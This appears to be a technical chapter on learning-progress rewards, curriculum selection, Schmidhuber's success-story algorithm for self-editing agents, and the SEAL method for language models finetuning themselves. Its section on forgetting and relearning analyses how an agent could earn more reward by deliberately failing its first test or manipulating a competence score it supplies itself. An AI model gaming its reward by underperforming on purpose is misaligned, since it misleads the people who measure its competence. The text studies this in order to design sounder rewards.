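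### Schmidhuber's formal account

Schmidhuber's theory has four parts: a model that predicts or compresses the agent's experience, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward for each improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner, the controller, that chooses actions to earn this reward. One of his measures of a model's quality is how far it compresses the data. Let $L(p,h)$ be the number of bits it takes to store the history $h$ with the help of model $p$, including the model itself and corrections for its mistakes. The simplest reward for an improvement is then

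$$r_{\text{int}} = L(p_{\text{old}}, h) - L(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

If the new model reduces the total number of bits needed to encode the agent's history from 10,000 to 9,400, the controller receives a reward of 600. Noise can't be compressed, so it produces no reward. Both models must be tested on the same history, including the newest observations, because otherwise a stretch of easily compressed experience would look like learning. A second version of the measure also counts computing time, and treats saving one bit as equivalent to halving the running time.

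Testing two models on the agent's entire history takes longer as that history grows, so Schmidhuber's working systems all used shortcuts. One design from 1991 trained a second network to predict how much the first would change as it learned. The second network could learn that noise has little lasting effect, because noise pushes a predictor back and forth. A 1995 design based the reward on how much each new observation changed the model's probabilities. In a later design, two modules bet against each other on the outcomes of small programs, so neither could win by using a regularity that the other had already learned.

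Progress rewards also shrink as the agent learns. The controller has to predict that a box which has produced large rewards will soon produce small ones, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that traditional reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee optimal behaviour when rewards change in this way.

### The strategic student

Manuel Lopes and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer applied the same measure to skills in 2012, in a problem they called the *strategic student*. A student has limited time to study several topics and wants the highest average score at the end. The student may choose the topic, the study method, or both. Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, show that many learning problems fit this description, including choosing among teachers, exploration strategies and ways of representing a task.

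If the student knows the learning curves and each extra hour on a topic improves learning no more than the one before, the greedy rule of always studying the topic whose curve is currently steepest is close to the best possible. If the curves are unknown, the student has to estimate them by trying the topics. For this case, Lopes and Oudeyer used a variant of the bandit algorithm EXP4, which combines several estimates of each option's recent value. The best plan usually moves from simple topics to complex ones, and it leaves some topics out when time is short.

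The condition on the curves matters. In an invented example, the student has six hours and three topics:

| Topic | Points gained in successive hours |
|---|---|
| A | 20, 10, 5, 2 |
| B | 8, 7, 6, 5 |
| C | 0, 0, 40 |

The greedy student studies A twice and B three times, spends the last hour on either for 5 more points, and finishes with 56. Three hours on C, two on A and one on B would earn 78. C shows no progress for two hours, so a rule based on recent progress abandons it before it improves. Because the rule measures only past improvement, it is short-sighted in the same way as the selector that never prepares in the six-round game.

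### Choosing goals, teachers and ways of learning together

In *Active Choice of Teachers, Learning Strategies and Goals* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2018), a simulated robot arm made both of the student's choices at once. The arm had one joint, and 14 numbers described each movement. It had to learn to throw a ball to various distances and heights, and to place a ball at various angles. Placing was harder because the arm had to come almost to a stop.

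The robot could explore by itself or ask one of three simulated teachers for a demonstration. After a demonstration, it could *mimic* the teacher, copying the movement with small variations, or *emulate* the teacher, pursuing the same result with its own movements. This gave it seven strategies. Teacher 1 could throw, and teachers 2 and 3 could place. The robot misread two of the numbers describing teacher 3's movements as their opposites, so mimicking this teacher failed, but emulating it worked.

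Each episode ran as follows:

1. The robot chose a region of possible results and a strategy, usually with a probability that rose with their past progress. In 5% of cases it chose at random.
2. It measured how close it could come to a goal, practised with the strategy, and measured again.
3. It divided the improvement by the number of movements tried, and averaged this over recent goals in the same region with the same strategy.
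4. It divided the average by the strategy's cost, which was 2 for asking a teacher and 1 for exploring alone.

When goals in one region gave different amounts of progress, the robot split the region and kept separate records for each part. The costs assigned to the strategies could also change its choice. If emulation improved competence by 0.06 per movement and solitary practice by 0.04, their scores after accounting for costs would be 0.03 and 0.04, so the robot would practise alone more often.

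After 8,000 movements, the robot had a lower average error than robots restricted to any single strategy. It rarely mimicked teacher 3 or asked teacher 1 about placing, and it emulated teachers 2 and 3 about equally. Over time it worked more by itself and focused more on placing. Nguyen and Oudeyer set the costs arbitrarily, and they left experiments with real robots and human teachers for later work.

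Their measure credits each improvement to the strategy in use at the time. They also explain that mimicry gives the robot a repertoire of movements that emulation and solitary practice later build on. Mimicry may therefore be responsible for some of the progress credited to those two strategies, even though it looked almost useless in the comparison when the robot relied on it alone.

### MAGELLAN: predicting progress across thousands of goals

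The robot could keep records by region because its goals were points in a space, where nearby goals tend to be similar. Goals in ordinary language have no such predefined space. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model agent to predict its own competence from the wording of a goal, so practice on one goal also updates its estimates for similar ones.

They tested it in Little-Zoo, a text world of furniture, plants and animals. The agent, a small language model with 248 million parameters, has to grasp an object or grow something. Growing a plant takes water and a seed, growing a herbivore takes a grown plant, and growing a carnivore takes a grown herbivore. Reaching a carnivore goal takes at least ten steps. In their goal sets, 80% of goals were impossible, often for subtle reasons such as a missing water supply. Another 16% were to grasp something, 3.2% to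 grow a plant, 0.7% to grow a herbivore and 0.1% to grow a carnivore.

MAGELLAN works in four steps:

1. The language model reads the goal and the scene, and a small added network turns its internal representation into a predicted probability of success.
2. The system trains this predictor on the outcomes of the 5,000 most recent episodes, with more weight on the latest ones.
3. It keeps the last 100 versions of the predictor. A goal's progress is the absolute difference between the newest version's prediction and the oldest's.
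4. It chooses goals in proportion to this progress, except for a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20%.

The four baselines differ in whether they stop training to test the agent or use only the results of practice, and in whether they keep a separate estimate for each goal or one for each of five expert-defined groups. One of these groups contains all the impossible goals.

In the grouped version, testing added about ten episodes for each training episode, because it ran 2,048 tests per group every 1,000 training episodes. The same number of tests on each of 25,000 separate goals would take 51 million episodes at every check, and Gaven and colleagues did not run that baseline. Practice records require no extra episodes, but 500,000 episodes spread evenly over 25,000 goals give only 20 attempts per goal. MAGELLAN needed no test episodes, and its competence estimates were about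 as accurate as those of the methods with expert groups.

In the main experiment, the agent trained for 500,000 episodes on 25,000 goals, with eight runs per method. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach at least 90% success in every category. With separate practice records for each goal, the agent never mastered carnivores. With records for each expert group, it learned faster than with MAGELLAN, partly because its random choices began by drawing one of the five groups. Once random choices have fallen to a fifth of the total, drawing a group first reaches a carnivore goal about once in 25 episodes, compared with about once in 5,000 when drawing from all goals.

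Gaven and colleagues also compared predicted with actual success on goals the agent had never practised. The table gives the average error over training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Goal type | MAGELLAN | Separate practice records | Practice records by expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
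| Mean | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Separate records get a perfect score in the carnivore row only by coincidence. They predict zero success for any unfamiliar goal, and the agent trained with them never succeeded at carnivores. MAGELLAN overestimated how well its agent's skill with carnivores would carry over to new ones.

When all the goals were replaced partway through training, MAGELLAN's advantage depended on what the agent was learning at the time. If it was in the middle of learning carnivore goals, it recognised the new ones as similar and kept improving, about as well as with expert groups. If it had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress anywhere, all its progress estimates were equally uninformative, and it reached the next skill sooner with expert groups. An agent that is making no progress on any goal can find some only through random trials.

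The predictor also had to change the language model's representation of goals, because when the researchers kept that representation frozen, the agent got no further than growing plants. Little-Zoo suits the method because its hidden goal families follow everyday categories that a language model can pick up. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from a small model in a controlled world to real open-ended learning.

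### Noise in the measurement

Learning progress is the difference between two estimates of the success rate, so it contains the errors of both. If an agent reaches a goal by luck half the time, and compares its last 50 attempts with the 50 before, chance alone gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.1. These errors average out to zero if the agent keeps the sign of the difference. If it takes the absolute value, they average 0.08, while a goal on which the success rate has really risen from 50% to 55% averages only 0.09. Taking the absolute value therefore brings back part of the noise trap, because pure luck looks like steady progress.

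Halving the error takes four times as many attempts. MAGELLAN reduces the problem by pooling evidence from similar goals, but pooling can also spread a mistake from one goal to others. In one variant, the predictor and the policy shared trainable parameters. The agent never mastered the carnivore goals, and its predictor grouped them with the impossible ones. Either failure could have caused the other, since a selector rarely chooses goals with no predicted change in performance.

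Fatemi (2026), in *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training*, picks problems for language models that have intermediate success rates, rather than measuring how much the success rate has changed. The method also retests solved and unsolved problems from time to time. A success rate is easier to estimate than a change in one but, like the advantage signal, it can keep favouring a problem that stays at 50%.

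### Progress on skills that do not matter

Given an endless supply of red boxes, a curious agent would keep learning their patterns forever, even if none were useful. Schmidhuber addresses this by adding the progress reward to the ordinary external reward, which leaves a person to decide how much each should count. Gaven and colleagues avoid this decision by treating every goal as equally valuable, which is reasonable when the aim is broad competence.

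Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) address it directly in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*. They argue that local signals such as progress miss much of what makes a task worth practising, so they ask a language model for two further estimates: how much learning the task would help with others later, and whether practising it now is likely to produce any progress. The second estimate might rescue topic C. On 256 goals in the survival game Craftax, the gains when all goals counted ranged from slightly faster learning to a larger advantage that lasted until the end of training, depending on how the learner carried skills between tasks.

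Curricula for training language models usually have an explicit target. *Actor-Curator* defines success as the expected reward over a fixed distribution of problems, so improving a single skill counts only to the extent that it raises that average. *PAC* (2026) adds learning progress to an advantage-based curriculum to divide training among tasks whose usefulness changes as the model improves.

Even a valuable skill can be measured badly. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained language models as mathematics tutors and rewarded them for a simulated student's learning gain. The reward favoured either teaching or telling the student the answer, depending on how the researchers measured learning. They recommend rewarding the tutor for what the student can do alone afterwards.

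### Forgetting and relearning

An agent rewarded for improving may earn more by getting worse first. Suppose its competence rises from 0 to 0.9, then twice drops to 0.2 and recovers. Its total reward depends on how the designer counts these changes.

| Rule | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Every change, with its sign | 0.9 |
| Absolute value of every change | 3.7 |
| Improvements only | 2.3 |
| Only improvements on the previous best | 0.9 |

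An agent that reached 0.9 and stayed there would earn 0.9 under every rule. Rewarding signed changes gives the agent no reason to forget, because each loss cancels the later recovery and the total equals final competence minus starting competence. This holds only if the evaluator measures the losses. If it tests a skill just before and just after practice, it misses whatever the agent forgot between sessions and then rewards the recovery. Nguyen and Oudeyer's robot used this kind of test, but it built its skills from a stored memory of past movements and so had little to forget. Neural networks forget more easily. After some goal replacements in Little-Zoo, success rates fell and did not recover within 50,000 episodes for agents that used random choice or separate practice records.

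Using the absolute value of progress is safer in MAGELLAN than it appears from the table, because progress there only determines what the agent practises. The policy that acts is rewarded for reaching the goal, so forgetting doesn't increase its reward. The risk is greater when the same policy both acts and receives the progress reward. Even with a separate selector, if practising one skill damages another, both show large absolute changes, and the selector may alternate between them with no lasting gain.

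Counting only improvements on the previous best also removes the reward for forgetting and relearning, although one lucky test can set a record that hides real progress for a long time. Under both this rule and the signed one, an agent can increase its reward by lowering its first score. An agent that can already succeed 60% of the time, but deliberately fails its first test, will earn 0.9 instead of 0.3 for finishing at 90%. If the agent also supplies the competence score, for example from how often its own answers agree, it could manipulate either the first score or the last. A designer can take the first measurement before progress earns any reward, or reward the final level of competence directly. The second option loses the main advantage of rewarding progress, which is that the agent receives reward for each step while it is still learning.

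## The success-story algorithm: undoing changes that do not pay

Progress measures such as Nguyen and Oudeyer's attribute an improvement to the strategy in use when it appeared. The success-story algorithm instead gives each policy change part of the credit for everything that follows it. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) described the first agent of this kind, and a series of papers up to 1999 developed it.

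The agent's clock starts at 0 and never resets, even if an observer would divide the run into separate trials. Almost any procedure can serve as a learning action, from a few arithmetic steps to a round of neural network training or a statistical analysis of past events, and its running time counts against the reward rate.

### The cycle

The algorithm keeps a running total of reward, written $R(t)$ for the total at time $t$, and a *stack*, which is a list where the last item added is the first to come off. The stack holds saved pieces of old policy, separated by *tags*. Each tag records a time and the total reward at that time. Schmidhuber and colleagues give the cycle as follows:

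1. The agent acts according to its policy until a check is due or the next action would change the policy.
2. At a check, the algorithm computes the reward per unit of time since the latest tag, and the same rate since the tag before it. If there is no tag before it, the second rate runs from the agent's birth.
3. If the first rate is higher, everything stays. If it is equal or lower, the algorithm restores the pieces of policy saved since the latest tag, removes that tag, and repeats the comparison with the tags that remain.
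4. Once a comparison succeeds, or no tags are left, the algorithm adds a tag for the current time.
5. If the next action will change the policy, the algorithm first copies the parts about to change onto the stack. The action then goes ahead and the cycle starts again.

The algorithm keeps or undoes all changes made between two tags as a group. Undoing them restores the earlier policy, but it cannot reverse what the agent did to its surroundings while the changes were in force, or recover the time that passed.

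Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$ be the times of the tags that survive a check at time $t$. The *success-story criterion* requires that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

The first term is the average reward per unit of time over the agent's whole life, and each later term is the average since a more recent surviving change. The criterion holds when the average since each surviving change is higher than the lifetime average and the average since any earlier surviving change. The algorithm enforces this at every check, emptying the stack if necessary.

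Suppose an agent makes change A at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at time 200, when the total is 30. The algorithm checks these changes at time 300, when the total is 40. The reward rate since B is (40 − 30)/100 = 0.10, and the rate since A is (40 − 10)/200 = 0.15. B's rate is lower, so the algorithm undoes B. A's rate is higher than the rate over the agent's whole life, 40/300 ≈ 0.133, so the algorithm keeps A.

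The outcome depends on when the check happens. Suppose B needed time to take effect and would have brought the total to 80 by time 400.

| Reward per unit of time | Check at 300, total 40 | Check at 400, total 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Since birth | 0.133 | 0.200 |
| Since A | 0.150 | 0.233 |
| Since B | 0.100 | 0.250 |

At time 400 the three rates are in increasing order, so the algorithm keeps both changes. If it had checked at time 300, it would have removed B just before B began to increase reward.

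The period since A consists of the stretch from A to B and the stretch after B, so B's rate exceeds A's exactly when the agent earns reward faster after B than it did between A and B. In the first check, the agent had earned 0.20 per step between the two changes and only 0.10 after B. The surviving tags therefore divide the agent's life into stretches, each with a higher reward rate than the one before. The algorithm can stop as soon as the latest change passes because the older changes passed at earlier checks, and a faster recent stretch only raises their averages.

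The algorithm credits or blames older changes for the effects of later ones. If the total at time 300 had been 30 instead of 40, the agent would have earned nothing after B. The rate since A would then have been 0.10, the same as the rate since birth, and the algorithm would have undone A too, although A doubled the reward rate while it was the only change in force. Undoing A is reasonable if A led to B, for example by making B more likely, but not if B was an unrelated accident. Later methods divide credit among changes more finely.

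### A safety net for an existing learner

In their first set of experiments, Schmidhuber and colleagues used the algorithm to guard a learner that already worked fairly well. The learner builds on *Levin search*, which looks for a program that solves a given problem and allots each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability. Programs that are short and made of likely instructions get the most time. In the adaptive version, each success changes the probabilities. If $P$ is the probability of drawing a certain instruction at a certain place in the program, and the successful program had that instruction there, the update is

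$$P \leftarrow P + \gamma(1-P)$$

The update multiplies the probabilities of the alternatives by $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The search then finds similar programs sooner. Whether this helps depends on the next problem, which the update rule does not take into account.

The test was a sequence of tasks in a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, each farther from the start than the last. The agent could sense only whether the fields ahead and to its left and right were free. Its programs used instructions such as "go forward until the left field is free, then turn left" and a jump instruction for repeating earlier steps. In each of the first ten epochs, the agent had to find goals 1 to 4. The next ten epochs added goal 5, the ten after that goal 6, and the last ten goal 7. Shorter paths earned more reward.

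| | Adaptive search alone | With the success-story algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the whole run | 1,820,000 | 873,000 |
| Steps in the first epoch of each of the four goal sets, added up | 980,000 | 671,000 |
| Steps in the last epoch of each goal set, added up | 29,700 | 9,920 |
| Changes still in force at the end | 996 | 63 |

Undoing changes cut the total search by more than half and left the learner with only 6% as many changes in force. Levin search with fixed probabilities needed about 39 million steps for the four first epochs alone, so most of the saving in those epochs came from adapting the probabilities rather than from undoing changes.

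The largest gain in a first epoch came with goal 6, where the number of steps fell from 192,000 to 85,000. The shortest program for goal 5 ended with an instruction to walk until blocked and turn right. The best program for goal 6 was the same except that it ended with a jump. After several successes with goal 5, the learner had made the jump very unlikely in that position. It then searched for a long time without enough new reward, so the reward rate since the recent changes fell. The algorithm undid some of those changes, which made the jump likely enough for the search to find the new program.

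The table compares the two methods at their best learning rates, chosen from the 95 that Schmidhuber and colleagues tried. The learner solved every task at every rate with the safety net, but without it only small rates worked, and at many others the learner failed to find some of the goals. The safety net would therefore help more than the table suggests when the best rate isn't known beforehand. The best rate was also four times as high with the safety net (0.2 against 0.05), which makes sense because a learner can take larger steps when something else removes the bad ones.

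The algorithm kept some changes that later hindered learning. In a second version of the experiment, the learner began with fresh probabilities whenever the set of goals changed. With the algorithm, the whole run then took longer, 1,050,000 steps, but the last four epochs took only 6,230 steps instead of 9,920. Old changes had helped the learner find acceptable programs for new goals quickly, but then made it harder to settle on the best ones. The algorithm kept these changes because reward had been coming in faster since the learner made them, which did not require them to be the best changes available.

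### Letting the policy edit itself

In the maze, a person had written the update rule and the agent could not change it. Schmidhuber first presented the method as *incremental self-improvement*, in which the agent composes its own update rules. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) calls a policy self-modifying if it contains the adjustable parts of the learning algorithm that adjusts it.

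The version that Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering tested in 1997 works like a very small computer with a partly random program. The policy is a row of 50 cells, each holding a probability for every number from 0 to 6. A pointer marks the current cell. The agent draws a number from that cell's probabilities, reads it as an instruction, and draws the instruction's parameters from the cells that follow. Five instructions are ordinary: add, subtract, multiply, copy, and jump back to the first cell. The sixth, *IncProb*, raises one probability in one cell by 15% and rescales the others so they still add up to 1. The seventh, *EndSelfMod*, ends an edit to the policy.

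For example, the agent might draw the numbers 5, 1, 1, 2. The 5 stands for IncProb, the next two numbers select cell 1 × 7 + 1 = 8, and the last number selects the entry in that cell. Cell 8 is where the program's third instruction begins, and 2 stands for multiplication, so the agent has made multiplication more likely as its third instruction. It could also have raised the probability of drawing a 5 somewhere, which would make it edit itself more often, or changed which cells its later edits are likely to address. The same instruction can change how the agent acts, how it learns, and how it changes its way of learning, so the design needs no separate levels for these.

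At the start all numbers are equally likely, and the edits are random. The success-story algorithm gives them a direction by removing edits that have not led to faster reward. An edit that makes better edits more likely tends to survive because those later edits bring reward. No probability can fall below 0.001, so the agent can always try any instruction. The rule that compares reward rates and restores old policies lies outside the cells, and the agent cannot edit it.

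Schmidhuber acknowledges that such an agent starts at a disadvantage because it has to search for ways of learning as well as for solutions. On many simple tasks, an ordinary algorithm with suitable built-in assumptions would be faster. The agent may make up for this later by finding regularities its designer did not know about. The designer can also reduce the disadvantage by supplying more powerful instructions, including complete learning algorithms.

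### Postponing the evaluation

The agent can influence when the algorithm evaluates its edits. An edit begins with the first IncProb after a check and ends when the agent draws EndSelfMod, whose parameter sets how many non-zero rewards must arrive before the next check. Between EndSelfMod and that check, IncProb instructions have no effect, so the policy stays fixed while the rewards arrive.

Waiting before a comparison lets the agent count reward that arrives late. In the worked example, an agent that had learned to wait until time 400 would have kept B. Another reason to wait, according to Schmidhuber, is that two changes may be useful together even if each would do harm by itself, so the agent must be able to finish a whole group of changes before any comparison.

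Postponing the check also protects bad edits temporarily, but the time spent waiting counts in the reward rate like any other time. In the 1994 version, the check came only once the agent had ended its edit. The minimum probability kept the expected delay finite, since the agent always had some chance of drawing EndSelfMod. In the 1997 version, an edit that stopped all reward would also delay the check. The minimum probability helps here too, because the agent can still find a rewarded sequence of instructions by chance, though that may take very long.

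*Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 2011) states that the agent automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. The published experiments only partially support this. In one of the 1994 runs, eight of the surviving changes altered the probability of EndSelfMod, so the agent adjusted when its edits ended, and it earned reward faster afterwards. Nobody measured whether the new timing made the evaluations more accurate. In the main 1997 experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the delay at five rewards, and the agent could choose only when to end an edit.

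### What self-editing agents learned

The 1994 experiments compared the agent with a copy whose editing instructions did nothing. In the first task, the agent had to write the correct number into each of 30 variables, and every 1,000 steps it received one point per correct variable. The copy averaged 1.4 points throughout the billion-step run, while the self-editing agent reached 10.5 after ten million steps and about 23.7 by the end. In the second task, the agent had to find its way through a small grid with obstacles, sensing only the adjacent cells. The copy needed 12,637 steps per trip on average, and the self-editing agent needed 79.7 by the end of its run.

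Progress on the grid came in bursts. The agent's shortest trip fell to 83 steps and then did not improve for more than five million steps, about twice as long as the agent had been learning until then. Over the next 2.4 million steps, the record improved six times, reaching 32. A selector guided by recent learning progress would probably have stopped choosing the task during the plateau. The success-story algorithm instead keeps the existing changes as long as the reward rate holds steady, and the agent goes on trying new ones.

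An agent that cannot learn is a weak baseline, and Schmidhuber presents these runs as illustrations of how the system behaves. They still show that random edits, filtered by reward rate, can add up to a much better policy.

The 1997 function-learning experiment set a harder problem. In each trial the agent received random numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and earned 1 point for leaving the right answer in a certain memory cell. The functions grew harder in five stages:

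$$x+y,\quad x+y-z,\quad (x+y-z)^2,\quad (x+y-z)^4,\quad (x+y-z)^8$$

The experimenters' program moved gradually from one function to the next, and only when the agent's rate of reward had recently increased. After about 100 million trials, the agent computed the last function almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracts $y$ from $z$, subtracts the result from $x$, squares that result three times and jumps back to the start.

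Over its life the agent made about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. The stack grew and shrank as the tasks changed. The algorithm undid changes that fitted only an earlier function and kept those that also served the current one. The agent soon began to use IncProb much more often, then used it less towards the end, when it had little left to learn. Schmidhuber and colleagues say this pattern gives only a vague idea of how far the agent had learned to direct its own editing. A direct test would have measured whether the agent learned a new function faster with its editing habits from late in the run than with the original random ones.

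They estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials to find the last function, a billion times as many as the agent took. But random search on the last function doesn't build on the easier ones, whereas the agent could keep the subtraction it had learned in stage two and add one multiplication at a time. Much of the billionfold difference must come from this sequence of tasks. The experiment didn't test another learner on the same sequence, so it doesn't show how much came from undoing changes.

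The two-agent task had no such staged schedule. Agents A and B moved through a space of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles and could see at most 50 pixels ahead. A had to find a key and open a door for B. B had to go through it, find a second key and open a second door, which cleared the way to the goal. Neither received any reward until one of them touched the goal. That agent then earned 5 points and the other 3, so they had reason both to cooperate and to compete.

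At first the two agents reached the goal only by chance, about once in 300,000 instruction cycles. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial became 60 times shorter (mean over four runs). Several variants of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, could not solve the task. Each agent's environment kept changing because the other agent was learning, which violates the usual assumptions of such methods. The success-story algorithm does not assume a fixed environment and needs only a clock and a record of reward.

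### A later comparison with deep learning

The 1990s experiments predate reinforcement learning with large neural networks. Bossens, Townsend and Sobey (2019), in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, rebuilt the self-editing agent and compared it with a deep recurrent Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action and has a memory of past observations. They used ten easy and ten difficult mazes, in which the agent saw only the four adjacent fields. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and returned the agent to a starting position, with no signal that a trial had ended.

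They also built a combined system whose self-editing policy could either give directions itself or hand control to the network, choosing for how long and with how much random exploration. The table shows the reward rate at the end of the run as a share of the best possible rate.

| Learner | Easy mazes | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing policy alone | just over 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
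| Network alone | about 0.7 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| Self-editing policy that can call the network | just over 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

On its own, the self-editing policy found little more than a generally favourable direction. It would have had to build any useful way of processing its observations from arithmetic instructions, one random edit at a time. This supports Schmidhuber's early advice to supply complete learning algorithms as instructions.

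In the difficult mazes, the network alone sometimes became trapped in side corridors and filled its memory with useless experience. The combined agent learned to rely on the network near the goal, where its advice was good, and to use it less in misleading corridors. With random starting positions, the combined agent got stuck significantly less often than the network alone. Its average reward was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant, and in the easy mazes the network alone did better. The agent's clock counted only moves in the maze, not computation, so these experiments did not test the idea that the agent should weigh the time spent learning against its benefit.

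### One trial per change

The success-story criterion guarantees that reward has come in faster since each surviving change, but not that the change was the reason. A controlled experiment would run the same agent many times with and without the change. An agent with a single life has only one observation for each change, the average reward since it happened. In place of further evidence, the method has to assume that whatever has appeared to speed up reward will remain useful until the next check, as Schmidhuber (1999) states in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning*.

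Luck can make this assumption fail, with lasting effects. Suppose that an agent earns 0.15 points per step on average whatever it does, but has a poor start and collects only 10 points in its first 100 steps. It then makes a change that has no effect. Its rate drifts back towards 0.15, which is higher than the earlier 0.10, so the algorithm keeps the useless change. More data will not correct the mistake, because the unlucky stretch used for comparison is over and gets no longer. After a lucky start, the algorithm would tend to undo a useful change for the same reason. The regret-balancing methods for choosing among learners include an allowance for chance, but the success-story algorithm keeps or undoes a change on any difference in rates, however small. Change A in the worked example followed exactly such a poor start, so it may have had no effect.

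Schmidhuber's answer is that an agent without outside knowledge of its environment has no other evidence to use. If it keeps a useless or harmful change, this is usually because later changes more than made up for the damage, and it can still reverse the change with a new edit. This answer is fair with respect to the reward rate, but a good later change still keeps a bad earlier one from being removed. The algorithm removes changes only from the top of the stack, so it cannot remove an old change and leave the newer ones in place.

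In the 1994 runs, the algorithm hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent surviving edits, and Schmidhuber concluded that an agent short of memory could safely discard the oldest saved policies. The old edits may have lasted because they were good, but the shielding may also have protected them, since the algorithm could reach them only by first undoing all the later ones.

Recent changes have the opposite problem. Bossens and colleagues found a peak in the number of surviving changes from the very end of each agent's life. Those changes had gone through only a few checks, so the algorithm had not had time to remove the useless ones. Any count of surviving changes, such as the 63 in the maze or the 200 in function learning, may therefore include some that later checks would have removed.

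### Environments that drift

The algorithm cannot distinguish the agent's effect on the reward rate from the environment's. If rewards rise steadily for outside reasons, the algorithm keeps useless changes. If rewards fall steadily whatever the agent does, it undoes every change, and Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that the algorithm makes little sense in such an environment.

A change of task can cause the same confusion. Suppose an agent learns a skill that raises its reward on one task from 0.5 to 1 per step. After 100 steps at the higher rate, a second task replaces the first and yields only 0.2 per step, however well the agent does. After another 167 steps, the average reward since the agent learned the skill has dropped below 0.5, and at the next check the algorithm removes the skill even though it did no harm. If the first task returns, the agent has to learn the skill again.

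Schmidhuber defended this behaviour in 1994. When conditions change, the algorithm undoes its changes in reverse order until it reaches a policy that works for both the old and new tasks, and he argued that an agent with no further information could not do better. The example shows that this argument depends on the tasks giving reward at similar rates. Bossens (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with limited prior knowledge in long-term environments*, studied agents that face different tasks in sequence and found that correcting for the tasks' different reward functions helps avoid this kind of forgetting. The agent must know which task it is facing to make this correction, which the original method does not require.

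### No promise about speed

Schmidhuber and colleagues do not estimate how quickly the agent improves, and they do not claim that it will ever find the best policy or that its reward will rise in every fixed interval. An agent that never changes its policy satisfies the criterion because its stack is empty. An agent that keeps trying changes will improve only if its instructions can express a useful change and the environment is regular enough for that change to remain useful. How long this takes depends on both conditions, and the long pauses in the 1994 runs suggest that it would be hard to predict from the agent's record. In simple mazes where the agent can see exactly where it is, established methods already work well, and Schmidhuber and colleagues expect little gain from theirs.

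Schmidhuber writes in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020) that the success-story agent justified its changes by growing statistical evidence but had no guarantee that they were the best ones. He says this motivated his later Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

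## Language models that write their own training instructions

The self-editing agents of the 1990s began with random edits and needed millions of steps to find useful ones. A language model can begin with plausible edits because its training text includes much advice about studying, teaching and programming. A plausible edit may still not improve the model, and finding out requires training the model on it.

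Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, presented a system called SEAL that trains a model to write better plans of this kind. Each plan is a *self-edit*, which contains text for the model to train on, settings for that training, or both. The training itself is *finetuning*, which means training an existing model further on a small amount of new data. SEAL does this with *low-rank adapters*, which leave each original weight matrix $W$ untouched and add the product of two thin matrices to it:

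$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers. If $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows, training adjusts only 256,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. Training so few numbers makes it practical to train a separate adapter for every self-edit and throw most of them away.

### SEAL's two loops

SEAL has an inner loop that tries out self-edits and an outer loop that improves the writing of them:

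1. The model reads a context $C$, such as a passage of text, and writes several self-edits.
2. The program finetunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. Each copy takes a test $\tau$, such as questions about the passage with the passage hidden.
4. The program trains the original model to write self-edits more like those that raised the score.

The success-story agent had only a single run, so it could observe the effect of each change only once. SEAL can try several self-edits on copies of the same model and compare the results, which leaves much less doubt about what caused an improvement. The program then discards the copies, so the outer loop teaches the model how to write self-edits rather than the contents of the passages.

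The outer loop looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{SE \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta)\,\big]\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta(\cdot\mid C)$ gives the probability of each self-edit $SE$ the model might write for $C$. The reward $r$ is 1 if finetuning on the self-edit improves the model's performance on the test, and 0 otherwise. In the experiment on passages, Zweiger and colleagues were stricter and reinforced only the best of five self-edits for each passage.

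### Why old rewards go stale

The weights $\theta$ appear twice in this objective. They determine which self-edits the model writes, and they are the starting point for finetuning. The same self-edit can therefore receive a different reward after each update of the outer loop.

A self-edit's recorded reward can become wrong after the model is updated. Suppose a self-edit raises a model's score from 40% to 60% and receives a reward of 1. After an outer update, the model starts at 55%, and the same self-edit lowers its score to 50%. The correct reward is now 0, but the recorded reward is still 1. Importance sampling, which lets some learners reuse another policy's data, doesn't fix this because it corrects only for how often the current model would write the self-edit. Zweiger and colleagues therefore use the current model to generate new self-edits and measure their rewards in every round.

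They also simplify the gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights. Strictly, it should include the effect of $\theta$ on the reward itself, but nobody can differentiate through the whole process of finetuning and testing. They treat the reward as a fixed number, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(SE \mid C)\,\big]$$

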